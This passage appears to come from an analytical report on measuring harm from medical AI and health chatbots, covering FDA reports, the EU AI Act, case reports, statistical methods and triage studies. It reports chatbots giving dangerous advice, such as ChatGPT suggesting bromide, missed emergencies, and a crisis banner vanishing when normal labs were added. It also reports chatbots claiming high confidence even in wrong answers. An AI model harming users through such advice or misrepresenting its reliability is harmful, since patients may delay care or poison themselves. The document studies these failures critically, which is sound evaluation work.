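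*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports made under these rules between 2010 and 2023, an average of just over one report per device. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose meter with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, in which the four most common product types account for 82% of reports, but both figures show that the reports are heavily concentrated.

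A product can have many reports without being dangerous. The glucose meter may have many users, or a maker that takes its reporting duties seriously. The database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from the meter's 275 reports. Some of those reports describe mistakes such as using expired test strips. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached their intended recipients.

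Companies classed 91% of the AI reports as malfunctions, against 77% for other devices. Only two reports were of deaths. Both people owned the glucose meter, and nothing suggested that it was responsible. Babic and colleagues also describe a patient whose heart analysis came back negative and who later had severe chest pain. A scan showed that the first result was wrong, and doctors sent the patient for urgent treatment. The company filed this as an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts. This is a rare example of false reassurance being reported to the FDA, probably because a second test contradicted the first. A few users of a home heart monitor noticed for themselves that it had shown a normal rhythm during their heart attacks, and one of them had put off going to hospital because of it. The manufacturer called these cases use errors because the monitor detects irregular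 rhythms, not heart attacks.

Many reports lack basic facts. All 943 lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Babic and colleagues put the share that did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional at 73%, although their counts come to 65%. Reports on other devices lack the location almost as often, at 90%, but lack dates and occupations less often than the AI reports do. Missing locations matter because an AI system that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients.

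Some failures would not show up in harm reports even if every field were complete. If a device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that is not evidence of a fault, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it estimates an 80% chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong, but no single patient's case reveals this. A triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it may generate no reports.

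### Who has to report

The American rules apply to products that companies market as medical devices, so they largely don't cover general-purpose chatbots. A company need not report serious injuries linked to its general chatbot's advice, though it would have to if the same advice came from a symptom checker that the FDA regulates as a device. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, when a reporter asked OpenAI about a man who had poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT, the company pointed to its terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosis or treatment.

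Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to report any "serious incident" to national authorities. This includes an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health. The word "indirectly" matters for advice. Draft guidance from the European Commission would also count misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Companies have complained that many terms in the definition are vague (DLA Piper, 2025).

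Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law came into force six days earlier. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates, which are 2 December 2027 for the requirements on stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those on systems embedded in products. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date arguably never changed. But the postponed sections include the test for which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until they apply. For software that is itself a medical device, Article 73 as adopted in 2024 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because European device law already requires makers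 to report deaths and serious injuries.

A general chatbot is not high-risk under the act unless its provider intends it for a listed use, such as emergency triage. Separately, Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A small company that builds a wellness chatbot on somebody else's model could fall outside both duties. Companies that must report can report only the incidents they know about, so the problem of linking remains.

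### What one case can establish

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he told the staff that he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood tests seemed to show far too much chloride, which was a clue, because bromide can cause a falsely high reading on the usual chloride test. With help from a poison control centre, the doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning. As he improved, he explained that he had wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

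Bromide almost certainly made the man ill. His blood contained 1,700 mg of it per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and his symptoms fitted bromide poisoning and faded as treatment cleared the bromide from his body. ChatGPT's role is less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a remark that context mattered, but no specific health warning, which makes the man's account plausible. But he had already decided to experiment on himself, and the answer he read was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. Without ChatGPT, he might have found bromide in a web search, though a doctor or dietitian would almost certainly not have suggested it.

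The case shows that a chatbot's answer can plausibly contribute to a serious poisoning, and it gives developers a specific question to test. It does not show how often this happens, or whether chatbots lead more people to poison themselves than they dissuade from bad diets. The case was also unusually easy to detect and explain, because bromide poisoning is now rare enough that doctors looked for an explanation, a laboratory could measure the bromide, and the patient lived to describe what he had done.

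Psychosis is much more common than bromide poisoning, so a case that follows heavy chatbot use is harder to interpret. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. They note that in such cases generally, it is unclear how far chatbots cause new illness and how far they worsen an existing one. No blood test could settle that question. Some people her age become psychotic every week, and many of them now use chatbots.

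### Observed against expected

Coincidences of this kind are predictable, and investigators can estimate how many to expect. If N people use a system, and people like them suffer some event at a rate r per week, then over t weeks the expected number of events is

E = N × r × t

An investigator compares this with the observed number, O, usually as the ratio O/E.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did the first half of this calculation in a September 2025 interview. He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, and concluded that about 1,500 people a week talk to it and still kill themselves (The Singju Post, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s interview on The Tucker Carlson Show*, 2025). *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (Roytburg, 2025) cites Altman's figure alongside the World Health Organization's, which is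 about 720,000 suicides a year. With the same 10% assumption, the WHO figure lowers the result to about 1,400 a week.

Altman added, "We probably didn't save their lives." That is true of anyone who died, but the 1,500 is an expected count, not an observed one. It is based on the assumption that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, though their rate may be higher or lower. The count would be the same whatever ChatGPT said to them. It leaves out anyone whom a conversation kept alive, and it isn't evidence that the people who died had mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

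Even if a count found exactly 1,500 suicides among users in one week, deaths caused and deaths prevented could be cancelling out. And if users were a lower-risk group, of whom only 1,200 would otherwise have died, the chatbot would have added 300 deaths. A count of publicly reported cases is even less informative. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and PolitiFact notes that others have also blamed the company for a suicide. On Altman's figures, about 78,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If twenty cases like Raine's became public in that year, they could all be coincidences, or they could be a small fraction of thousands of deaths that a different reply would have prevented. Reading the conversations may help explain each case, but knowing that there were twenty is almost no help in estimating the rate.

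The method works better with a narrow group, a short period and a complete count. Say an app tells 200,000 people with chest pain that they can stay at home, and a death register shows that 30 of them died of a heart attack within a week. People with chest pain are at higher risk than others of the same age, so the general population is too low a baseline. It gives an expected number of 10 and a ratio of 3. Now suppose a nurse line gives the same advice to people with the same complaint, and one in 8,000 of them dies of a heart attack within a week. On that baseline the expected number is 25, and chance alone would produce 30 or more deaths about 18% of the time.

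When O comes from voluntary reports instead of a register, missing reports lower the ratio. If people report only three of the 30 deaths, the ratio to an expected 25 is 0.12, and the app appears to save lives. A low ratio is therefore no reassurance, but a high one is a serious warning, provided the reports are genuine and the expected number is about right. Even one case of bromide poisoning attracts attention because the expected number of people eating sodium bromide in place of salt is close to zero, which makes the ratio high.

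### Estimating the cases on no list

Two incomplete lists of the same kind of harm can give a rough idea of how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. Suppose a regulator has 60 reports of people who delayed treatment after a chatbot reassured them, a patients' charity has collected 50, and 10 people appear on both lists. The regulator's list contains 10 of the charity's 50 cases, or 20%. If it contains 20% of all cases too, there are 60/0.2 = 300. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ cases with m in common, the estimate is

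N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists name 100 different people between them, so about 200 are on neither. With only ten matches, the estimate is imprecise. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 282, with a 95% confidence interval from about 150 to 410.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. But the charity may refer its members to the regulator, or both may learn of cases from the same newspaper. Severe and dramatic cases also tend to end up on every list. Suppose the true number is 600. Independent lists of 60 and 50 would share about five people, and the formula would give the right answer. If referrals raise the overlap to ten, the estimate falls to 300, half the true number, because the shared cases make each list look more complete than it is. If the sources tend to find different cases, the estimate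 is too high. A charity for survivors and a coroner's file of deaths would have nobody in common, and the formula would give infinity.

Poor matching also causes errors. If the charity's records omit names and dates, a clerk may count one person as two, which reduces m and inflates the estimated total. Missing fields like those in the FDA's database would make such mistakes likely.

A harder problem is that people contact the regulator or the charity about a chatbot only after somebody has linked the harm to it. Cases in which nobody made that link cannot appear on either list, so the estimate of 300 leaves them out. If people make the link in only one case in ten, the total would be nearer 3,000, and comparing the two lists could not reveal this.

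### Looking for harm directly

Investigators can avoid some of these gaps by choosing a group of users and finding out what happened to them, instead of waiting for reports. Randomized trials do this for both users and a control group, but they are usually too small to detect rare harms.

HHS OIG (2022) used record review, in which trained readers search patients' notes for harm whether or not anyone complained. It found harm in 25% of hospital patients and judged 43% of the harm events preventable. Record review can catch a delay if the notes contain the times. But it is slow, and for advice given at home, the notes usually begin when the patient reaches the hospital. Reviewers could find cases like the man with the damaged heart only if staff had asked every patient with chest pain whether they had consulted an app and what advice they got. The doctors in the bromide case similarly recommend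 that clinicians consider AI when asking where patients get their health information.

Follow-up calls reach people who never went to hospital. A company could phone a random sample of users a week after they asked about chest pain, ask what they did, and compare their answers with the stored conversations. This doesn't depend on users choosing to complain, but the dead and the very ill still won't answer, so callers have to try relatives and treat silence as a possible bad outcome. Detecting rare harms also takes many calls. If 3,000 users all answer and none has come to harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, because the upper 95% confidence limit after zero events in n people is about 3/n.

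A company can link its user records to hospital admissions and death registers. This can cover every user it can identify, including those who have died, and doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting harm. The count of 30 heart-attack deaths in the earlier example could come from linkage, but probably not from any other source. Linkage requires users' identities, a legal basis for matching them, and often the cooperation of several health systems. People who use a chatbot without an account can't be matched, and they may have the least access to a doctor.

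A linked record shows that a user died, but not whether the advice contributed. Investigators can use linkage to find people who died or entered hospital soon after the app told them to stay at home, then read their conversations and medical notes. They might find that in ten of the 30 deaths, the user had typed that the pain was spreading down one arm, and the app still suggested an antacid. The developer would then know which advice to fix first. To work out how many of the ten would have lived with better advice, investigators would still have to estimate how many would have called an ambulance and how many of those the hospital could have saved.

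## Accuracy tests and experiments with invented cases

Testers can look for bad advice before it harms anyone. They write a vignette, which is a description of an invented patient with an agreed correct answer. They then enter the description into the software and compare its advice with that answer. Most of these tests concern triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Testers count cases of under-triage, where the software advises too little urgency, and over-triage, where it advises too much.

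Semigran and colleagues introduced the method for symptom checkers in 2015, when they audited 23 programs. Harvard Medical School described the audit as probably the first of its kind. The team took 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources. A third of the patients needed emergency care, a third needed an ordinary appointment and a third could look after themselves. Two physicians decided the correct answers, and a researcher with no other role in the study entered the cases. The programs gave the right triage advice 57% of the time and listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time.

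Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, tested 22 apps on the same 45 cases in 2020. The median app made the right triage decision 56% of the time, compared with 59% in the 2015 data. Among apps that could recommend self-care, over-triage was almost three times as common as under-triage in 2015. By 2020 the two were about equally common, and the apps missed more than 40% of emergencies. The small change in accuracy does not reflect this shift, which matters because a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

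Vignettes are also tidier than real complaints, because clinicians usually write them already knowing the diagnosis. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, add that when an app asks about something the vignette leaves out, the person entering the answers has to guess, and clinicians guess differently from laypeople. Basing vignettes on real patients can help, but the choice of patients can bias the result. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used cases that people had triaged wrongly and that had been reported to regulators, and the symptom checker got 91% of them right. This doesn't show that the software beats human triage overall, because the test left out every case that people had triaged correctly, and the software may get some of those wrong.

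### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with test results or examination findings added. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions combined a Black or white patient, a man or a woman, an obstacle such as lack of insurance or none, and a remark from a friend or relative or none. The chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers, and for half of the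 vignettes they accepted either of two adjacent levels.

The chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, the result that made the news. That figure represents 33 of 64 responses, which came from running four vignettes sixteen times each with small changes. The vignettes covered two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and in all 33 the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the chatbot did not under-triage in any of those 128 responses. Repeating a vignette with small changes shows how consistent the advice is, but the 52% figure still reflects only two conditions.

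In 83 of 128 responses (65%) about patients who could have stayed at home, the chatbot recommended more urgent care than necessary. Most of these 83 responses recommended a scheduled appointment, and none recommended the emergency department.

The remark from a friend or relative was sometimes a false alarm and sometimes a false reassurance, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). The summary of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* attributes this to relatives playing down symptoms and reports that most shifts were toward less urgent care. That majority was 21 of 40 shifts, and the 40 include the eight without a remark. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.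 In urgent and emergency cases with a single right answer, according to the paper's supplement, the chatbot under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses with a remark and 20 of 112 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Such a remark can therefore change a borderline recommendation, but the test gives no sign that it makes the chatbot miss clear emergencies.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained only symptoms and history, but in none when they added normal blood results. Vignettes are very good at exposing this kind of fault because a tester can give the software the same patient twice with one detail changed, which, as Holland pointed out, nobody can do with a person. But the tester still can't see what would happen to the patient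 after either version of the advice.

### Follow-up questions and forced answers

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson said the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Under the test's prompt, the chatbot had to choose one letter from A to D even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues still consider their test lenient, because real users leave out symptoms that the vignettes stated clearly. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, replied in Healthcare Brew (2026) that people will realistically use it that way anyway.

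In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the test format matters. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave one version of each of the 60 vignettes to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, and 21% when they kept the patient's words but required a single-letter answer.

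The replies behind the 50% don't confirm the original result, although the figure appears to. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical reply told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two of the six models then judged the replies by converting each into a letter. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. They often scored this reply as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a missed emergency. When asked to choose a letter themselves, all six models picked the emergency department every time.

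The format may not have caused all the errors, because each format drew a fresh response and the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation improves triage, but they withdrew that claim after the larger experiment contradicted it. Across all 60 vignettes, accuracy differed much less between formats, ranging from 79% to 84%. Comparing the models' 17% with 52% is also unfair, because ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in the versions that the six models saw.

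There is also a dispute about the correct answer. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the asthma patient to the emergency room. The physician who audited the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed, noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. One physician's opinion is weak evidence, but the disagreement matters because ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls from 52% to 16% (five of 32 responses) without the asthma vignettes.

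Neither study let a model ask a question and receive an answer, so OpenAI's objection remains untested. In the prose condition, 37% of replies included a question for the patient, and 60% made going to hospital depend on information the model didn't have. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so every model gets the same reply to the same question. That would be a fairer test of the models, though some real patients will close the app after the first message without answering.

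Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the original 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. It under-triaged in eight of 64 emergency responses (12.5%), all to prompts without test results. The relative's remark had no detectable effect. OpenEvidence over-triaged 68% of the cases suited to home care, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did. It also declined to choose a level for 65 prompts, 31 of which had a single correct answer. Excluding refusals, its accuracy on prompts with a single correct answer was 71%, against 66% for ChatGPT Health. Counting refusals as errors lowers its accuracy to 67%, and the advantage almost disappears. The gap in missed emergencies is much larger, but it is still based on asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

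Under-triage rates differ in tests that use other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems and found under-triage in four of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and eleven from Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged psychiatric emergencies, and the chatbots had rated their confidence as high in all of them. They also rated it as high in 96% of all their answers, so users could not rely on the rating to identify errors.

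### The Oxford experiment

In all of these tests, someone who knows what matters gives the software a complete description of the case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead had ordinary people consult the model about the case. The study randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

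Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, imagining they were the patient. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions a sensible person might consider. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list. The team collected 600 responses in each of the four groups.

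Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of responses and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those participants' odds, which works out to just under half of its responses. No model group differed significantly from the controls in choosing the right level of care, and 43% of all responses were right. With 600 responses per group, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of three or four percentage points.

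The transcripts show where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the share was about 26 points lower when the model talked to a participant than when it worked alone. Much of this drop was probably because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the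 other was told to lie down in a dark room.

An even larger drop, of at least 34 points, came between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 39% were on the list, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

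The tests that developers usually run would not have revealed these losses. The models generally passed multiple-choice exam questions on the same conditions. On some topics they scored above 80%, while participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right level of care 57% of the time, and they were far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of the human participants.

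Data collection ended in October 2024, and companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. The cases were also made up, and people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University noted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Better medical knowledge alone would not close the gap, since the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but asking users better questions might. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) scores newer models on whether they ask key questions before giving advice. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people who brought their own health questions preferred a chatbot that asked about their situation to one that rarely did, but that comparison measured satisfaction, not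 whether they made better decisions. No one seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with the models of 2026, so it is unclear how far the gap has closed.

On the project's web page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The experiment supports this for naming medical conditions with 2024 models, but not for deciding where to seek care, because the groups did about equally well on that task. The cases were also invented, so nobody's health was at stake.

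### From error rates to harm

Randomization makes the Oxford comparison fair, but the answers it compares are about imaginary patients. Using those answers or the 52% figure to estimate harm requires facts about real users that neither design provides.

The mix of emergencies is one of them. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 88% of the asthma responses, 16% of the ketoacidosis responses and none of the responses about textbook emergencies. If wₖ is the share of users' emergencies that are of type k, and uₖ is the under-triage rate for that type, the overall rate is

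u = Σ wₖuₖ

The 52% figure weights the asthma and ketoacidosis cases equally and gives no weight to other emergencies. If 10% of real emergencies were like the asthma case, 5% like the ketoacidosis case and 85% like the textbook ones, the same chatbot would under-triage about 10% of emergencies. Kopka and Feufel therefore recommend sampling vignettes from real cases in realistic proportions.

The error rate could be higher or lower when the symptoms are real. The Oxford participants earned £2.25 and did not have the symptoms they read about. A person with a severe headache might describe it more carefully than someone reading about one, might be too frightened to answer questions, or might call an ambulance without opening an app.

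People also differ in what they do with the advice. In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Among people who use AI for this, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 30 (48%) said they followed the advice, but this group was small and the figure covers health information in general. People may be more willing to follow advice to stay at home than advice to seek care that could involve a long wait.

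What matters most is what users would have done otherwise. Suppose E users have an emergency, and a share f of them follow the chatbot's advice. The chatbot wrongly tells a share u to wait, and a share s would have waited without it. Those who ignore the advice do what they would have done anyway. Among those who follow it, a share u now waits instead of a share s, so the change in the number of delayed emergencies is

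E × f × (u − s)

provided that the people who follow the advice are otherwise like those who don't. The table applies this to 100,000 users of a chatbot that under-triages 52% of emergencies. All the other inputs are invented.

| Users with an emergency | Follow the advice | Would have waited anyway | Delayed by the advice | Sent sooner by the advice | Net change in delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
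| 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 208 | 48 | 160 more |
| 100 | 50% | 20% | 21 | 5 | 16 more |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 42 | 10 | 32 more |
| 1,000 | 50% | 70% | 78 | 168 | 90 fewer |

The columns for people delayed and people sent sooner also assume that the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to what each person would have done, though the net change doesn't depend on that. In the last row, the chatbot misses more than half of emergencies but still reduces delays, because its users would have missed 70% of them on their own. If one delay in twenty causes lasting harm, eight more people suffer lasting harm in the first row, and four or five fewer do in the last row.

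The result also depends on the test format. Using the 17% that six other models scored on the original prompt changes the first row from 160 more delays to 15 fewer.

Vignette tests offer only a hint about s. A review cited in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* included four studies of laypeople, who triaged between 47% and 62% of cases correctly. Using the 45 vignettes from 2015, Schmieding and colleagues found that no app beat laypeople at both spotting emergencies and spotting complaints that needed no care. But these people were also reading about invented patients, and their overall accuracy doesn't measure the share of real emergencies in which they would stay home.

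The same formula works for over-triage. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 users have complaints that need only home care. The chatbot tells 65% of them to see a doctor, half follow its advice, and 40% would have booked an appointment without it. The result is 60,000 × 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.40), or 7,500 extra appointments. If 80% would have booked anyway, the chatbot prevents 4,500 appointments.

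## Studies of symptom checkers and chatbots with real users

Studies that use invented cases cannot show what users do with a chatbot's advice or what they would have done without it, even when the participants are ordinary people, as in the Oxford experiment. Studies of people with real complaints have mostly measured satisfaction, plans and mood, because these are easier to record than hospital admissions.

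### A symptom checker in the waiting room

Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction*, tested the Ada Health app at two emergency departments and an emergency practice in Berlin. They enrolled 442 adults who had come in without a referral and whose condition a triage nurse had judged less urgent. They excluded anyone who already knew what was wrong or had consulted a symptom checker about it. A random half of the patients answered Ada's questions on a tablet before seeing a doctor, who received a printout of the app's report. The other half received usual care.

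The main outcome was patients' satisfaction with their interaction with the doctor, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team had decided beforehand that a difference of five points would matter. The average was 78.5 with the app and 80.8 without it, and the estimated difference was −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −6.3 to 1.1). A five-point benefit is therefore very unlikely, but a five-point harm is still possible. The groups also did not differ clearly in their satisfaction with care or their anxiety after seeing the doctor, and doctors were about equally satisfied in both groups.

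Patients gave more favorable answers when the team asked them directly about the app's effect on the interaction. Of the 164 who answered, 66 (40%) said it had helped, three said it had done harm and 95 (58%) said it had made no difference. Doctors also rated the report helpful more often than unhelpful for tasks such as taking a history, though most chose neither. Schmieding and colleagues conclude that patients and doctors predominantly described the app's impact as beneficial, but this is true only of those who noticed an impact.

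The null result on satisfaction and the patients' favorable answers about the app can both be right. The satisfaction scores compare people who used the app with similar people who did not. Patients who were asked directly about the app had to estimate Y(1) − Y(0), the difference it made to their own visit, but none of them had seen the same doctor on the same day without it. A patient who has just had a good conversation with a doctor may give the app some of the credit, or may be polite about it because the staff provided it.

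The app may also have helped a little. Suppose the 66 patients (40.2%) who said it helped each gained g points, the 1.8% who said it harmed them each lost g points, and the rest didn't change. The average gain would be (0.402 − 0.018) × g, or 0.384g, which is below the confidence interval's upper limit of 1.1 only if g is under 2.9. So if those 66 patients were right, the app raised their scores by less than three points out of 100, unless it lowered the scores of people who thought it had made no difference. The questionnaire may also have failed to measure what they valued, such as having their symptoms in order before the doctor came in.

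Studies of web searches show the same mismatch. Schmieding and colleagues cite a survey in which 150 of 196 emergency patients who had looked up their problem online said this improved their relationship with the doctor. But a randomized trial of such searches found no effect on satisfaction or anxiety.

The Berlin trial also has weaknesses. In the app group, 47 of 220 patients did not provide usable answers on the main outcome, against 32 of 222 in the other group, so the patients compared were not quite the ones the team had randomized. The app group was also about five years younger on average, and the team could not explain why. Doctors looked at the app's report for only 60% of patients. About a third of the app's users felt more anxious immediately after using it, but nobody measured the other group's anxiety at that point, so the increase may have come from waiting for a doctor rather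 than from the app. Most importantly, everyone in the trial had already gone to get care, so it could not test the app's main purpose, which is to send people to the right place.

### Plans before the app and visits after it

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of Ada among people who were still choosing where to seek care. The study, ESSENCE, ran from November 2023 to October 2024 inside the patient app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. The 1,470 adults enrolled stated what care they planned to seek, answered Ada's questions, read its report and then stated their plan again. The app showed links for booking a video consultation or another kind of appointment only after they had finished these steps. The team searched CUF's records for visits over the next 14 days and emailed everyone who had none.

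A third of the participants changed their plans immediately after reading the report, and the share who were unsure what to do fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. The team found out what 721 people eventually did, and the table covers the 717 of them who had stated a first plan.

| Type of care | Planned before using the app | Used afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 117 (16%) | 302 (42%) |
| Specialist | 356 (50%) | 214 (30%) |
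| Emergency care | 96 (13%) | 152 (21%) |
| Home or pharmacist | 55 (8%) | 49 (7%) |
| Not sure | 93 (13%) | – |

The shift from specialists to primary care is large. Emergency care also rose, although Cotte and colleagues list reduced emergency visits among the changes they observed. Of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. Physicians could rate 29 of those cases and judged that 27 had not needed emergency care. But 93 people who had not planned an emergency visit made one. The physicians rated 95 emergency visits as appropriate, 54 of them by people who had first planned something else. The app may have led some of these people to seek care promptly, while others may have gone because their condition got worse.

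A panel of three senior CUF physicians judged that, of 382 people who did not go to the emergency department, 29.8% had planned appropriate care and 64.4% went on to get it. Immediately after the report, though, the share with an appropriate plan had risen only from 30.0% to 35.3%. Most of the improvement came later, after people had seen the booking links and had been ill for up to two more weeks. Cotte and colleagues had no record of which links people opened, and they accept that they cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of convenient booking.

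The analysis also exaggerates the improvement because it left out everyone who made an emergency visit. An unnecessary emergency visit could therefore make a person's plan wrong, as it did for 27 of these 382 people, but not their actual care. This could account for about seven of the 35 percentage points.

These changes measure the app's effect only if people would have carried out their first plan without it. The study's data make that hard to believe. Of the 659 people with a known outcome who stated a plan after reading the report, only 45% followed that plan. For the first plan, the figure was 41%. If more than half of people abandon a plan they made just after reading advice, many would surely have abandoned their first plan without any advice, for example because their symptoms eased or worsened, the specialist had no free appointments, or a relative insisted on the hospital. If 35%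 of these people would have ended up in primary care anyway, the app's effect on primary care was seven percentage points, not 26.

The 721 people are also an unusual group, about 2% of the 33,746 the app invited. To take part, they had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which mainly appeals to people who already intend to see one. The team never learned what happened to the other half of the 1,470. Of 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, five later needed observation in an emergency department. This is only mildly reassuring because CUF's private hospitals require a large deposit, so many patients who need admission go to public hospitals, whose records the team could not see.

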